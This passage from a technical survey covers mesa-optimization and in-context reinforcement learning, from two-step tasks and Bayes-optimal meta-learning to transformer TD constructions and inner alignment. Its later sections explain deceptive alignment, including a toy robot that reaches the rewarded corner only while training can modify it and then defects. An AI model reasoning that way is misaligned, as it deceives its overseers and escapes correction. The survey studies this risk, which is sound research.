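The experiment used a task that neuroscientists developed to distinguish two kinds of decision-making. A model-free system stores a value for each action and raises it when reward follows. A model-based system plans using a model of how the world works.

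In Wang and colleagues' version, each episode starts with a choice between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to room X with probability 0.75 and to room Y with probability 0.25. For B, these probabilities are reversed. One room gives a coin with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A random draw at the start of each ten-episode trial decides which room is better, but the odds of reaching each room from each action never change.

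The revealing episodes are those with an unlikely transition. Suppose the player chooses B, lands in X against the odds and finds a coin. A simple model-free system repeats B, because reward followed it. A planner concludes that X is probably the better room and switches to A, the usual way to get there. The two kinds of system give these predictions for the next choice:

| Last episode | Simple model-free system | Model-based system |
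|---|---|---|
| Likely transition, coin | repeat | repeat |
| Unlikely transition, coin | repeat | switch |
| Likely transition, no coin | switch | switch |
| Unlikely transition, no coin | switch | repeat |

The network's choices fitted the right-hand column, even though the algorithm that trained it was model-free. Its performance fell to chance when the experimenters removed the reward from its input, as happened in the bandit tasks.

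The pattern is weaker evidence for search than Scholl took it to be, because a version of the counter produces it too. Each visit to a room gives one clue about which room is better, and the clue is correct with probability 0.9. A player can tally these clues and follow a stored rule of choosing A if X is ahead and B if Y is ahead. After an unlikely transition followed by a coin, this player will switch actions, as a planner would. Because the transition odds never change, training can store the link between rooms and actions in the weights, so the network doesn't have to work it out during the trial.

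Wang and colleagues noted that a model-free system can show the same behaviour if it represents the state of the task suitably, and they suspected that their network worked this way. Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, tested the idea on their own recurrent networks. They fitted several families of models to the networks' choices, and model-based planning and latent-state models fitted best. Latent-state models infer a hidden condition of the task, such as which room is currently better. Only the latent-state model's choice-by-choice predictions agreed with the networks' action probabilities, and the networks moved closer to that model with more training.

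More varied tasks might produce something closer to search. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, a method that computes the value of each position from the values of the positions after it. A stored route is useless in a maze the network has never seen. Scholl similarly found it hard to imagine a network quickly finding exits from mazes without doing something one could reasonably call searching. Wang and colleagues expected meta-reinforcement learning to produce procedures in a "grey area" between model-free and model-based.

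Scholl joked that he had become a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search everywhere. Shah responded that any generally intelligent policy must be able to learn quickly, so if quick learning counts as search, every such policy is a mesa-optimizer by definition. Experiments could then neither raise nor lower the probability that a future system will be one. This is a good reason to keep using the strict definition, even though its boundaries are unclear, because the claim that a network meets it could turn out to be false.

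### Bayes-optimal play

These networks can do better than the simple-heuristic objection suggests. A network that collects 89 coins per trial on the easy bandit is not running the stay-or-switch rule, which averages fewer than 82, so behaviour can rule out some mechanisms. According to a common Bayesian account of what remains, the trained network acts as if it started with a probability for every task it might face and revised those probabilities after each result.

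Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why training should have this effect. It is easiest to see in a network that only predicts what comes next. During training, a random draw selects a task z, which the network cannot see, and the network receives a penalty for poor predictions. Many different tasks could have produced the same record, and the network has to give the same prediction for all of them. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is

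P(next | record) = Σ P(z | record) × P(next | z, record),

where the sum runs over all the possible tasks. This is an average of what each task would predict, weighted by the task's posterior probability, meaning its probability given the record so far. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network. The tasks behind any given record turn up in training in these proportions anyway, so a network that fits the data well reproduces the average.

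The easy bandit has only two possible tasks, "left is better" and "right is better". With d for the difference between the clues, as before, the posterior probability that left is better is

b = 9ᵈ / (1 + 9ᵈ).

When the record is "left 0, right 1, right 1, right 0", d is −2 and b is 1/82, or about 1.2 per cent. The predicted chance of a coin is about 11 per cent for the left arm and 89 per cent for the right.

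How the network uses these probabilities depends on the outer loop. If training teaches it to predict the actions of experts who know the better arm, the best policy is an average of the experts' policies weighted by them, which is known as Thompson sampling. At this point it would pull left 1.2 per cent of the time. If training maximizes reward, the network should instead add up each arm's expected coins over both tasks, weighted by the same probabilities, and pull the arm with the higher total, so it would never pull left here. Ortega and colleagues call this second policy Bayes-optimal. No other policy earns more on average across the training tasks.

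Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks come close to this ideal. They trained ten recurrent networks on each of ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with optimal solutions they could calculate. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. Networks from separate training runs behaved differently at first but almost identically by the end of training. For the bandits, they compared total rewards instead of individual choices, because more than one policy can be optimal.

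This is strong evidence about what the networks do, but many programs can compute the same optimal mapping from records to actions. The counter and the planner are both Bayes-optimal on the easy bandit, and so is a table that lists the right arm for every value of d. Mikulik and colleagues' reference agent for the bandits chose the arm with the highest Gittins index, using indices the researchers had computed in advance. It played optimally by looking up stored numbers, which is not a search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

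Ortega and colleagues call this arrangement "amortized", meaning that the heavy computation takes place during training and the finished network only has to apply its result. In their account, the network's memory works as a state machine, which moves from one state to another with each new input. To predict the tosses of a biased coin, a state needs to record only the number of heads and tails so far, so heads followed by tails leads to the same state as tails followed by heads. If every possible bias is equally likely at the outset, the best prediction for the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so this is again a counter with a simple formula. They also note that training runs with different random starting points can produce different state machines, some with more states than the task requires.

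Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states. They trained one network to translate the memory states of the Bayes-optimal agent into those of the trained network, and another to translate in the opposite direction. They then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. The translations worked well, so the two kinds of agent seem to keep track of similar information. But on a measure that compared only the states, untrained networks often did about as well as trained ones. The team suspected that this was because even a random recurrent network retains traces of its inputs, which a good translator can recover. Even a perfect match would show only that the network stores the right tally, not how it gets from the tally to an action.

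The theory also assumes that training finds the best solution available, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The regression networks of Raventós and colleagues are a counterexample, because above the task threshold they did not converge to the Bayesian predictor for their training tasks. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) makes the more careful claim that a trained model behaves "as if" it performed Bayesian inference.

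### Trained to learn, or learning unasked

In the 2020 debate, "spontaneous" could mean that a learner's algorithm was not programmed, or that the learner appeared when its designers wanted something else. Wang and colleagues (2018) call the inner algorithm an "emergent effect" because nobody programmed it, but they had deliberately set up the conditions for it to emerge and got the kind of system they wanted.

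Most of the clear cases of in-context reinforcement learning were deliberate. Duan and colleagues, Laskin and colleagues, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, and the teams that applied RL² to language models all set out to train agents that learn new tasks. Their results show that training can produce an inner learner when its designers want one, but they provide much less evidence about how often this happens by accident.

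One older experiment comes closer to producing a learner by accident. Wang and colleagues reinterpreted a navigation study by Mirowski and colleagues, who had trained agents to find a goal in a simulated maze. The layout stayed fixed, but the goal moved to a new place for each trial. A trained agent needed about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on each later visit. A network without memory did not improve this way. Mirowski and colleagues had not described this as learning to learn, yet it fits the description of in-context reinforcement learning. Although the learner was unplanned, it was an obvious part of doing the task well, because the agent received its last action and reward as inputs and a moving goal practically requires an agent to remember where it found the reward.

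Ortega and colleagues argue that inner learners can arise even without a set of separate tasks. They imagine a system that predicts a single endless stream of observations. Because its memory has a finite number of states, it must return to at least one of them repeatedly. If the stream is divided at each return to that state, every piece begins with the same memory state, though the world may be in a different state. To the system, each piece looks like a new task with unknown settings, so training the weights on long stretches of the stream is effectively training on many tasks. They warn that designers cannot easily control what such a system learns to learn, and they describe possible undesirable effects as an open problem in AI safety. However, their argument covers prediction and does not show that the resulting learner would respond to reward.

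Language models are the best-known real example of learning that developers didn't ask for. GPT-3 was trained to predict text, but it also picked up tasks from examples in its prompt. Demski saw no reason to think that an inner learner in a text predictor would be less goal-directed than one in a reinforcement learning agent, and he suspected that people assumed so only because text prediction sounds harmless. But he also took seriously the view that GPT-3 mostly recognizes tasks it already knows. Given a few sums in the prompt, it may recognize that the task is arithmetic without learning any arithmetic. Kwon and colleagues found that false scores helped language models nearly as much as true ones, which raises a similar doubt about reward. The systems that most clearly learn from reward in context are therefore mostly ones that researchers trained to do it, while the role of reward is much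 less certain in language models, where learning in context appeared without being asked for.

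## What has been found inside networks that learn from reward in context

Researchers cannot distinguish the counter from the planner in the bandit example by behaviour alone, so they have to look at a network's weights and activations. Most have studied small transformers, and many have looked for temporal-difference (TD) learning, a textbook algorithm.

### The temporal-difference update

TD learning estimates values. The value of a state is the discounted sum of the rewards that a given policy can expect to collect from that state onward. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm corrects its estimate V(s):

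V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The part in brackets is the TD error, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the estimate for s is 0, the reward is 1, the estimate for s′ is 0.4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 − 0 = 1.36, and the new estimate is 0 + 0.5 × 1.36 = 0.68.

The algorithm can update before the episode ends because it uses V(s′) in place of all the rewards after the first one. But V(s′) may be wrong, so the algorithm has to repeat its updates until information about later rewards reaches earlier states.

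TD learning in this form only predicts rewards. Theorists have made much more progress on estimating the values of a fixed policy (policy evaluation) than on finding a better one (control).

### One update per layer

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) shows how a transformer could run TD learning without changing its weights. The construction uses a simplified form of attention. Attention lets each position in the input collect information from the others in proportion to a match score, and the simplified form, linear attention, applies the raw scores.

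The input has one column for each of the n transitions in the context. Column j contains a list of numbers xⱼ describing the state the agent left, a second list γx′ⱼ describing the state it reached (already multiplied by the discount factor), and a slot eⱼ that starts out holding the reward. One more column describes the state q whose value the network has to estimate, and V(q) starts at 0. With the right weights, each layer makes two changes:

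V(q) ← V(q) + (α/n) Σⱼ eⱼ (xⱼ · x_q)

eₖ ← eₖ + (α/n) Σⱼ eⱼ xⱼ · (γx′ₖ − xₖ)

The first line updates the estimate for q using the errors of all the transitions, giving more weight to those that started from states similar to q. The second line updates the errors when the estimates change. The TD error of transition k rises by γ times the change in the estimate for the state it reached and falls by the change in the estimate for the state it left. A slot that initially held a plain reward therefore always holds the current TD error.

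Suppose a context has two transitions: from A to B with reward 1, and from B to the end of the episode with reward 0.8. The match score is 1 for identical states and 0 otherwise, γ = 0.9, and α = 1. Dividing α by n = 2 gives an effective step size of 0.5.

| Layer | Error for A → B | Error for B → end | New estimate for A | New estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.6 |
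| 3 | 0.61 | 0.2 | 1.235 | 0.7 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1.72 | 0.8 |

The first layer gives A credit only for its own reward. The reward that follows B starts to count towards A in the second layer, which can use the estimate for B from the first. An ordinary program would repeat this update many times in a loop, but the transformer runs it once per layer, so after three layers the estimate for A is still well below 1.72. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the error approaches zero as the number of layers grows, provided that the input lists every state and the exact probabilities of what follows it.

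### Weights that training found

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer, with the same weights in every layer, on 4,000 random variants of a standard test problem called Boyan's chain. The outer loop, itself a form of TD learning, trained the network only to estimate values accurately, and every entry in the weight matrices was free to change. Averaged over 30 runs, the trained weights closely matched the construction, apart from an overall scale. The same architecture can also implement a rival method called residual gradient, but training didn't produce it.

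This result is the best evidence so far that an outer loop can produce a recognizable reinforcement learning algorithm that was not in its training targets. It depended on varied training, as the work on task diversity would suggest. When the transition probabilities or the state descriptions were the same in every task, the TD weights did not appear. A one-layer network learned a simpler version that ignores the next state. Ignoring it loses nothing, because all the estimates start at 0 and the first update depends only on rewards.

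The accompanying proof covers much less than the experiment and concerns a single layer. It shows that once the weights are in a certain set, the average training update keeps them there. It doesn't show that training ever reaches this set, and some weights in the set don't implement TD learning. The team also constructed weights that implement residual gradient and two variants of TD learning, but gave no evidence that training would find any of them.

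Wang, Chandra and Zhang added a proof that the TD weights are a global minimizer of the training loss, so no other weights have a lower loss. This is a reason to expect training to produce them, but other weights may have an equally low loss, and the proof doesn't show that training reaches a global minimum.

### Softmax attention and chain of thought

Two papers of May 2026 brought the theory closer to the transformers in common use. Standard attention applies a function called softmax, which turns the match scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, constructed a softmax layer in which transition j has the share

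Kⱼ = exp(xⱼ · x_q) / Σₘ exp(xₘ · x_q)

in the update for state q. Each layer then adds the TD errors in these proportions. The result was a new algorithm, which they called "weighted softmax TD".

Softmax attention weights are never exactly zero, so errors from one state affect the estimates for others. The convergence proof therefore assumes that more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention goes to transitions that start from that state. With γ = 0.9, that is over 95 per cent. Under this condition, each extra layer shrinks the error by at least a constant factor until only the error due to limited data is left.

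They also trained a three-layer network on 3,000 tasks, but fixed some of its weights in advance so that it could not overwrite its record of states and rewards. They display the weights from the point in each run when the network most resembled the construction. Training therefore passes close to weighted softmax TD, but these weights are weaker evidence about what the network computes at the end of training.

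Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, used generated steps in place of additional layers. Their network has one linear attention layer, which reads the context and outputs a list of numbers, w, that defines a value estimate for every state. The network appends w to its input and runs again. Each run performs one TD update averaged over all transitions in the context, so 16 generated steps replace 16 layers. These steps only loosely resemble a language model's chain of thought, which is a series of written sentences.

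Here the team proved that the error falls geometrically with the number of steps, down to a floor that depends on the length of the context. The proof needs only a single sampled run of experience, whereas the 2025 result assumed exact probabilities. The experiment used 5,000 tasks and left every weight free. Averaged over ten runs, the trained network's weights showed the same pattern as the construction. Both May papers also proved that their constructed weights minimize a training loss. One proof holds in the limit of long contexts and many layers, and the other in the limit of many generated steps.

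### From estimating values to choosing actions

These networks estimate how well a policy will do when something else is following it, but they don't act themselves. A third paper from May 2026, Liang and Lai's *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, addresses control.

The paper gives a construction in which a single linear attention layer performs one update of SARSA, a relative of TD learning that estimates a value for each pair of state and action. A similar construction performs an actor-critic update, which adjusts a policy and a value estimate together. In both cases the network outputs updated parameters, and a program outside the network uses them to choose actions, collects new experience, and passes it back to the network for the next update.

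Liang and Lai trained the networks on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions each. For every example, they calculated the correct update and penalized the network for deviating from it. The trained weights matched the construction, and on 100 new tasks the networks closely tracked the real algorithms and came near the best possible policy. One network also found the shortest safe path along the edge of a cliff in a grid unlike its training tasks. Unlike the TD networks, these networks were trained to reproduce the algorithm's updates.

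The paper gives what its authors believe is the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning. If training starts close enough to weights that implement the update, it converges to such weights exponentially fast. Earlier work had not shown that training would move towards them. The guarantee does not cover a network that starts far from such weights.

In the actor-critic version, Liang and Lai also did part of the computation in advance, giving the network a term with each transition that described how the policy's parameters affected the chosen action. When they supplied the raw features instead, the network no longer recovered the exact update.

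In October 2026, Mo, Zhao and Kong did the same for Q-learning in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*. SARSA corrects its estimates using the action the agent actually took next, while Q-learning uses the best action available next, so it can learn a good policy from the records of a poor one. Their construction needs two layers. The first weights each action available in the next state in proportion to exp(value/τ), so nearly all the weight goes to the best action when the temperature τ is low. The second uses the result to apply the update.

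Training again penalized differences from a teacher's update, but only in the final output. The first layer still learned to compare actions as the construction predicted, and the trained network almost always ranked the same action best as Q-learning did. Sharper comparisons, which require a lower temperature τ, take longer to learn. Near the solution, the worst-case number of training steps grows as 1/τ⁵, so halving τ multiplies it by 32.

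A layer that scores several candidates and favours the best one could count as a very short search, like the modified counter in the bandit example. But the network uses this comparison only to help correct an estimate about a past transition. The next action is again chosen outside the network.

### Mazes without a textbook algorithm

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, started with a trained network and tried to find out what it was doing, whereas all the projects above started with a known algorithm and looked for it in the weights. They gave a three-layer transformer the record of an exploratory walk through an unfamiliar environment, including any rewards, followed by the agent's current position. They trained it to output the best action from there, so the outer loop used correct answers instead of reward. Some environments were five-by-five grids, and others were branching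 mazes, with 127 positions in the test maze. The descriptions of the positions were new in every test environment.

In the grids, the network did almost as well as possible once its record contained a single reward, and better than a Q-learning program trained to convergence on the same records. After seeing only a roundabout route to the goal, the network took a shorter one in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for a chance policy.

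Fang and Rajan first checked whether the network was a value learner. They trained simple decoders, called linear probes, to read the value of the current position from the activations. This worked in the grids, but the probes decoded values based on straight-line distance to the goal more accurately than values based on the moves the agent could make. In the branching mazes, the probes were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent through the maze.

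The researchers then looked for planning. A planner should consider the steps between its position and the goal, but the network's choices depended mainly on memories of states near its position or near the goal. When the researchers blocked its access to memories of the states in between at the moment of choice, it still chose correctly.

The network seems to use a different method in each kind of environment. In a grid, it arranges the positions on an internal map, calculates the angle from the current position to the goal, and moves in that direction. In the branching test maze, turning left or right is the best move at only six positions, all on the path from the root to the goal. As the network processes its record, it marks the memories that lie on this path. To choose an action, it checks whether the current position appears in a marked memory. If so, it takes the turn. Otherwise,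 it heads back towards the root.

This is good evidence against planning at the moment of choice, but the network may have planned earlier. The marks seem to spread outwards from the reward as the layers process the record, much as a planner might work backwards from a goal and save the result. This would resemble the amortized computation that Ortega and colleagues describe, except that the network would do the heavy computation within a single task instead of during training.

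The findings also show the risk of looking only for textbook methods. Fang and Rajan contrast them with earlier studies that inferred model-based planning from behaviour, but accept that other tasks might produce such planning.

### TD-like signals in a language model

The networks so far were all trained specifically on reinforcement learning or navigation tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for similar mechanisms in Meta's Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. They had it play a game with two choices per episode. The first choice led to one of two states and earned nothing, and the second earned a reward that depended on both choices. The model played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random actions in the first seven episodes of each run. It often learned the best policy,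 while the smaller 8-billion-parameter version stayed at about chance.

A Q-learning model fitted its choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards, and much better than a model that repeated past actions. The study then used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe another network's activations as combinations of a few features, which are often easier to interpret than the activations themselves. One feature in block 34 of the model's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learning model, and it jumped when the game's rewards or transitions changed unexpectedly.

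A correlation of 0.58 means the feature shared about a third of its variation with the TD error, and the team had picked the best match from many candidates. Their interventions are stronger evidence. When they set the feature to zero before each choice, the model did worse and behaved less like a Q-learner. Removing the feature in the same block that had the lowest correlation did not make the model's choices less like Q-learning. Setting the TD feature to −10 also weakened the signals for values and TD errors later in the network.

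In a second experiment, Llama read records of Q-learning agents moving through a grid and predicted their next actions. It predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones. Kwon and colleagues' results with false scores suggest the opposite, though the tasks were very different. Switching off four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error, made Llama's predictions of the agents' actions much worse, while switching off control features made little difference.

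These experiments show that the features affect how the model performs, which a correlation alone could not show. They don't establish that the model runs the whole TD algorithm, because a signal for surprising outcomes could be useful to several kinds of learner. A third experiment makes it more likely that the model does run it. Llama read a random walk through a network of connected places, with no rewards, and Demircan and colleagues again found features that matched TD errors, here for predicting which places would come up later. The model may therefore use the same mechanism for prediction in general, including predicting reward.

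### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The clearest evidence of search inside a trained agent comes from a network that plays Sokoban, although this network doesn't learn from reward in context. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Researchers at DeepMind trained the recurrent network in 2019 by model-free reinforcement learning. It had no built-in planner, yet it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

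Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that such an agent uses the time to plan. They trained linear probes on its activations to predict, for each square of the level, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions gave a map of the agent's intended route, which became more accurate as the network kept computing before the agent moved. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network changed them when part of a plan would not work.

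The team then edited the Sokoban agent's activations to represent a different route. The agent often followed this route even when a shorter one was available, so the plans were guiding its actions. In Fang and Rajan's mazes, by contrast, blocking access to the middle of the route made no difference to the choice.

But the Sokoban agent can see the whole level from the start, and its goal is the same in every level, so it has nothing to learn from reward during play. Search and in-context reinforcement learning can therefore occur separately, and finding one in a network is not evidence of the other. The strict definition of an optimizer also requires a separate, explicit objective by which the network scores its plans, and the Sokoban experiments provide weaker evidence for this than for the search.

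### An internal loss is not yet a goal

Some researchers use "mesa-optimization" for something quite different from planning. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues studied transformers that receive pairs of inputs and targets and have to predict the target for a new input. They showed that a linear attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent on the loss

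L(w) = (1/2n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w · xⱼ)²

which measures how badly a linear rule w fits the examples in the context. The step is

w ← w + (α/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w · xⱼ) xⱼ

This is the TD update with the discount factor set to 0 and the target y in place of the reward. They found that trained networks behaved much like this construction and called them mesa-optimizers. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extended the idea to networks that predict the next item in a sequence. Early layers paired each item with the one after it, and later layers fitted a rule to the pairs.

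The term is reasonable in one respect, because the network contains a procedure that reduces a loss and that no programmer wrote. Whether gradient descent counts as search under the strict definition is debatable, since it improves one candidate instead of comparing many. If it does count, it searches through possible rules for predicting data, and the loss scores those rules, not states of the world.

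In the two-transition example, TD learning ends with estimates of 1.72 for A and 0.8 for B. If both rewards were negative but the same size, it would end with −1.72 and −0.8, and the errors would be just as small. An accurate forecast of a bad outcome gives as low a prediction loss as an accurate forecast of a good one. TD learning also isn't gradient descent on a prediction loss, because each update treats the estimate for the next state as a fixed target, even though that estimate depends on the same parameters.

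The fitting procedures described here work on data already in the context, so they can reduce their errors only by changing the rule. A predictor whose outputs affect the world might also reduce its errors by making the world more predictable, which is a possible concern for some systems.

An internal estimate becomes part of a goal only if something uses it to choose actions. An agent can use the same estimates and TD errors to seek reward, by picking the action with the highest estimated value, or to avoid it, by picking the lowest. In Liang and Lai's system, a readable program outside the network chooses the actions. In an RL² agent, the rule for choosing actions is somewhere in the trained weights, and finding a TD error in the activations doesn't reveal which actions that rule selects.

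## Whose objective the inner learner pursues

Training on reward rules out a network that uses accurate value estimates to avoid reward, because it would score badly. Many other possibilities remain, some of which would show only after training ends.

### What the outer loop selects

With the average over tasks written out, the outer objective is

J(θ) = Σ_z p(z) × E[G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ | π_θ, z],

where p(z) is the probability that training draws task z and π_θ is the policy that the weights θ produce. The weights affect J only through that policy. If two networks choose each action with the same probability after every record that training can produce, they have exactly the same J, however different their internal computations are.

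Hubinger and colleagues put the problem in two lines:

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

In the first line, the outer loop picks weights using the base objective, O_base. In the second, an inner optimizer, idealized as perfect, picks the policy that scores highest on its own objective, O_mesa. O_mesa does not appear in the first line.

Their example is a lamp that lights only if someone pressed a button ten seconds earlier. The outer loop rewards light. A model that maximizes light and a model that maximizes button presses will both press as often as they can. The training data do indicate which objective is rewarded, since the reward arrives with the light rather than the press, but the outer loop compares models by their behavior, which is the same for both.

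When several inner objectives tie on J, other factors have to break the tie, such as which objective is simplest, takes the least compute or is easiest to reach in small steps. Most arguments about inner objectives are therefore about these factors.

### Five candidates

The obvious candidate for an RL² network's objective is the observed reward, which it receives as a number in its input. On a plain slot machine, nothing else in the input distinguishes the good arm from the bad one, and the performance of Wang and colleagues' network fell to chance without the reward input. The number also has the same meaning in every task, so the rule "do what has raised this number" works whether a task involves coins or food. Training therefore strengthens that rule in every task, but strengthens a rule about coins only in tasks that have coins.

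A second possibility is that the inner learner pursues the training reward, which the network never receives and can only estimate. This is most plausible when the observed number is sometimes wrong or missing, because a model that estimates the training reward then scores higher than one that follows the observed number. The model must also know enough about training to make the estimate, which is implausible for a network with 48 memory units but much less so for a language model that has read about reinforcement learning.

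Third, the inner learner may pursue features that went with reward in training, such as a colour, a place or a kind of object. Hubinger and colleagues see this as computation done in advance. If the outer loop has already identified which features are valuable, the inner learner can use its computation to get them instead of to identify them. In their evolutionary analogy, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much more computation than disliking pain. Pursuing such features works only if their link to reward is fairly stable, and it saves the most computation in complex environments, which also offer the most features to choose from.

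Some tasks have no fixed feature for the inner learner to pursue. In *What is inner alignment?*, alignment researcher Jan Leike imagines a language model trained to play board games from written rules, with a new game in every trial. The winning condition changes each time, so training favours a model that extracts the goal from the text. A model given a few worked examples in its prompt also has to infer the goal. In such cases the inner learner would pursue the user's intent, as inferred from the task. This is the strongest candidate for the inner learner's objective in language models that follow instructions.

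The last possibility is that the inner learner has no objective. The counter on the easy bandit plays optimally by keeping a tally and following a stored rule, and nothing found so far inside small bandit networks requires more than that to explain. "Collects coins" would still describe the counter's behaviour in training well, but how far that description holds in new conditions depends on the rule.

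### Internalization and modelling

Information about the base objective can reach a model through the outer loop, which writes it into the weights, or through the model's input at run time. Hubinger and colleagues call it internalization when the inner objective itself moves towards the base objective until the two agree robustly. They call it modelling when the base objective becomes part of the model's representation of the world, which can leave the inner objective unchanged.

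In the corrigible form of modelling, the inner objective points to the model's information about the base objective, so the model pursues whatever the base objective turns out to be. In the deceptive form, the model has a different objective and satisfies the base objective only because training would otherwise change the model's own objective.

A toy example shows the logic of deception. A robot on a three-by-three grid runs for five episodes, and training can modify it only after the first and second. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. If it goes to B in the first episode, training modifies it so that it never goes there again, and it gets only one visit. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and B in the last three, it gets three visits. The example assumes the robot knows all this. More generally,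 Hubinger and colleagues say deception requires an objective that extends across weight updates, some model of the base objective and of being selected for it, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end.

Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect either internalization or modelling of the base objective. A penalty on computing time favours internalization, because the model spends no time finding out what to aim for. Modelling can have a shorter description, because the environment supplies part of the objective on every run. Modelling may also happen sooner, since a model with memory that lasts across episodes could work out the base objective faster than small weight updates can adjust its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this an important special case.

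*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that a system that models the base objective is more likely to be deceptive than corrigible. A corrigible system's objective has to point to a model of the base objective, but a system that already has such a model, and meets the other conditions for deception, is likely to be deceptive by then. Its good behaviour removes most of the pressure to change its objective. That objective is probably wrong, because many objectives besides the right one fit the training data. However, deception may be less likely because watching for chances to defect takes computation that an aligned model could spend on the task. The paper describes the whole analysis as speculative.

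An RL² bandit network mixes internalization and modelling. Its weights encode something like "raise this number", and its input shows which arm does so. This is closest to the corrigible form, but the network follows a number in its input, so whoever controls that number controls the behaviour. The deceptive form hardly applies, because the network's memory resets after each trial, the network receives no information about weight updates, and J never rewards anything that happens after an update. An agent whose memory survived the updates would be closer to meeting the conditions for deception.

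### Misalignment when the reward is missing

Leike defines inner misalignment using meta-reinforcement learning. In his version, the model receives observations but no rewards, and the outer loop calculates the reward and updates the weights at the end of each trial. To do well, the model has to learn which observations go with reward and adjust its behaviour between episodes. It must therefore contain some representation of the reward function, though usually one that is hard to locate. The model is misaligned if this implicit reward function differs from the desired one on a task at test time. The definition doesn't require the model to search, so even a network that only keeps a tally could count as misaligned.

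His toy example is a bandit that returns an observation o instead of a payoff, where the hidden reward is r = f(o) for some fixed function f. In a small version, each pull shows a pair (colour, shape), each either 0 or 1, and only shape pays, so f(colour, shape) = shape. In every training trial, one arm always shows (1, 1) and the other always shows (0, 0), and a coin toss decides which arm is which. A network that tries each arm once and then stays with the one it scores higher earns a total reward of 99 in 100 pulls.

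The score could be

w × colour + (1 − w) × shape

for any w from 0 to 1. Every value gives 1 for the paying arm and 0 for the other, so training cannot tell them apart. At test, arm A shows (1, 0) and arm B shows (0, 1). The scores are now w for A and 1 − w for B.

| What the network internalized | Coins in training | Arm it settles on at test | Coins at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (w = 1) | 99 | A | 1 |
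| Equal mixture (w = ½) | 99 | neither | 50 on average |
| Shape (w = 0) | 99 | B | 99 |

The colour learner gets its only coin from its one exploratory pull of B, so it does far worse than random pulling. It still learns well. It explores, remembers and commits, and if the arms change places in the next trial, it will find A again just as quickly. Leike cites a real maze agent that similarly went for colour over shape.

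Adding the payoff to the input would seem to solve this, since one pull of A would then show a bright colour and no coin. But in training as described, colour already identifies the paying arm, so the outer loop gains nothing from a network that also reads the payoff. Suppose instead that colour and payoff point to different arms in a fraction q of the training trials. The colour learner now averages

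99(1 − q) + q = 99 − 98q

coins per trial, while a learner that follows the payoff still gets 99. With q at 5 per cent the gap is 4.9 coins per trial, and the outer loop has something to select on. An observed reward in the input is therefore no guarantee that the inner learner pursues it. The reward also has to tell the learner something that the other inputs do not.

Leike proposes retraining the model on the new tasks, using a reward function that the developers still trust for those tasks. This reduces the inner problem to problems that developers have to solve for outer alignment anyway, but it only works if they notice that the tasks have changed. The model may cause the change itself. Leike imagines a game-playing model whose toxic language drives users away. Those who remain prefer different games, whose winning conditions the model misreads.

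### Rewards that differ by design

A gap between inner and outer objectives is not always a fault. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward function a learning agent should have if a separate measure, fitness, determines its success. They define the optimal reward function as the one that gives the highest expected fitness over a distribution of environments. The search over reward functions corresponds to the outer loop, and ordinary reinforcement learning within one lifetime corresponds to the inner loop, although this inner loop changes stored values instead of learning in context.

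In one experiment, an agent lives in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for each step the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst. Agents penalized too heavily for thirst drank so often that they neglected to eat.

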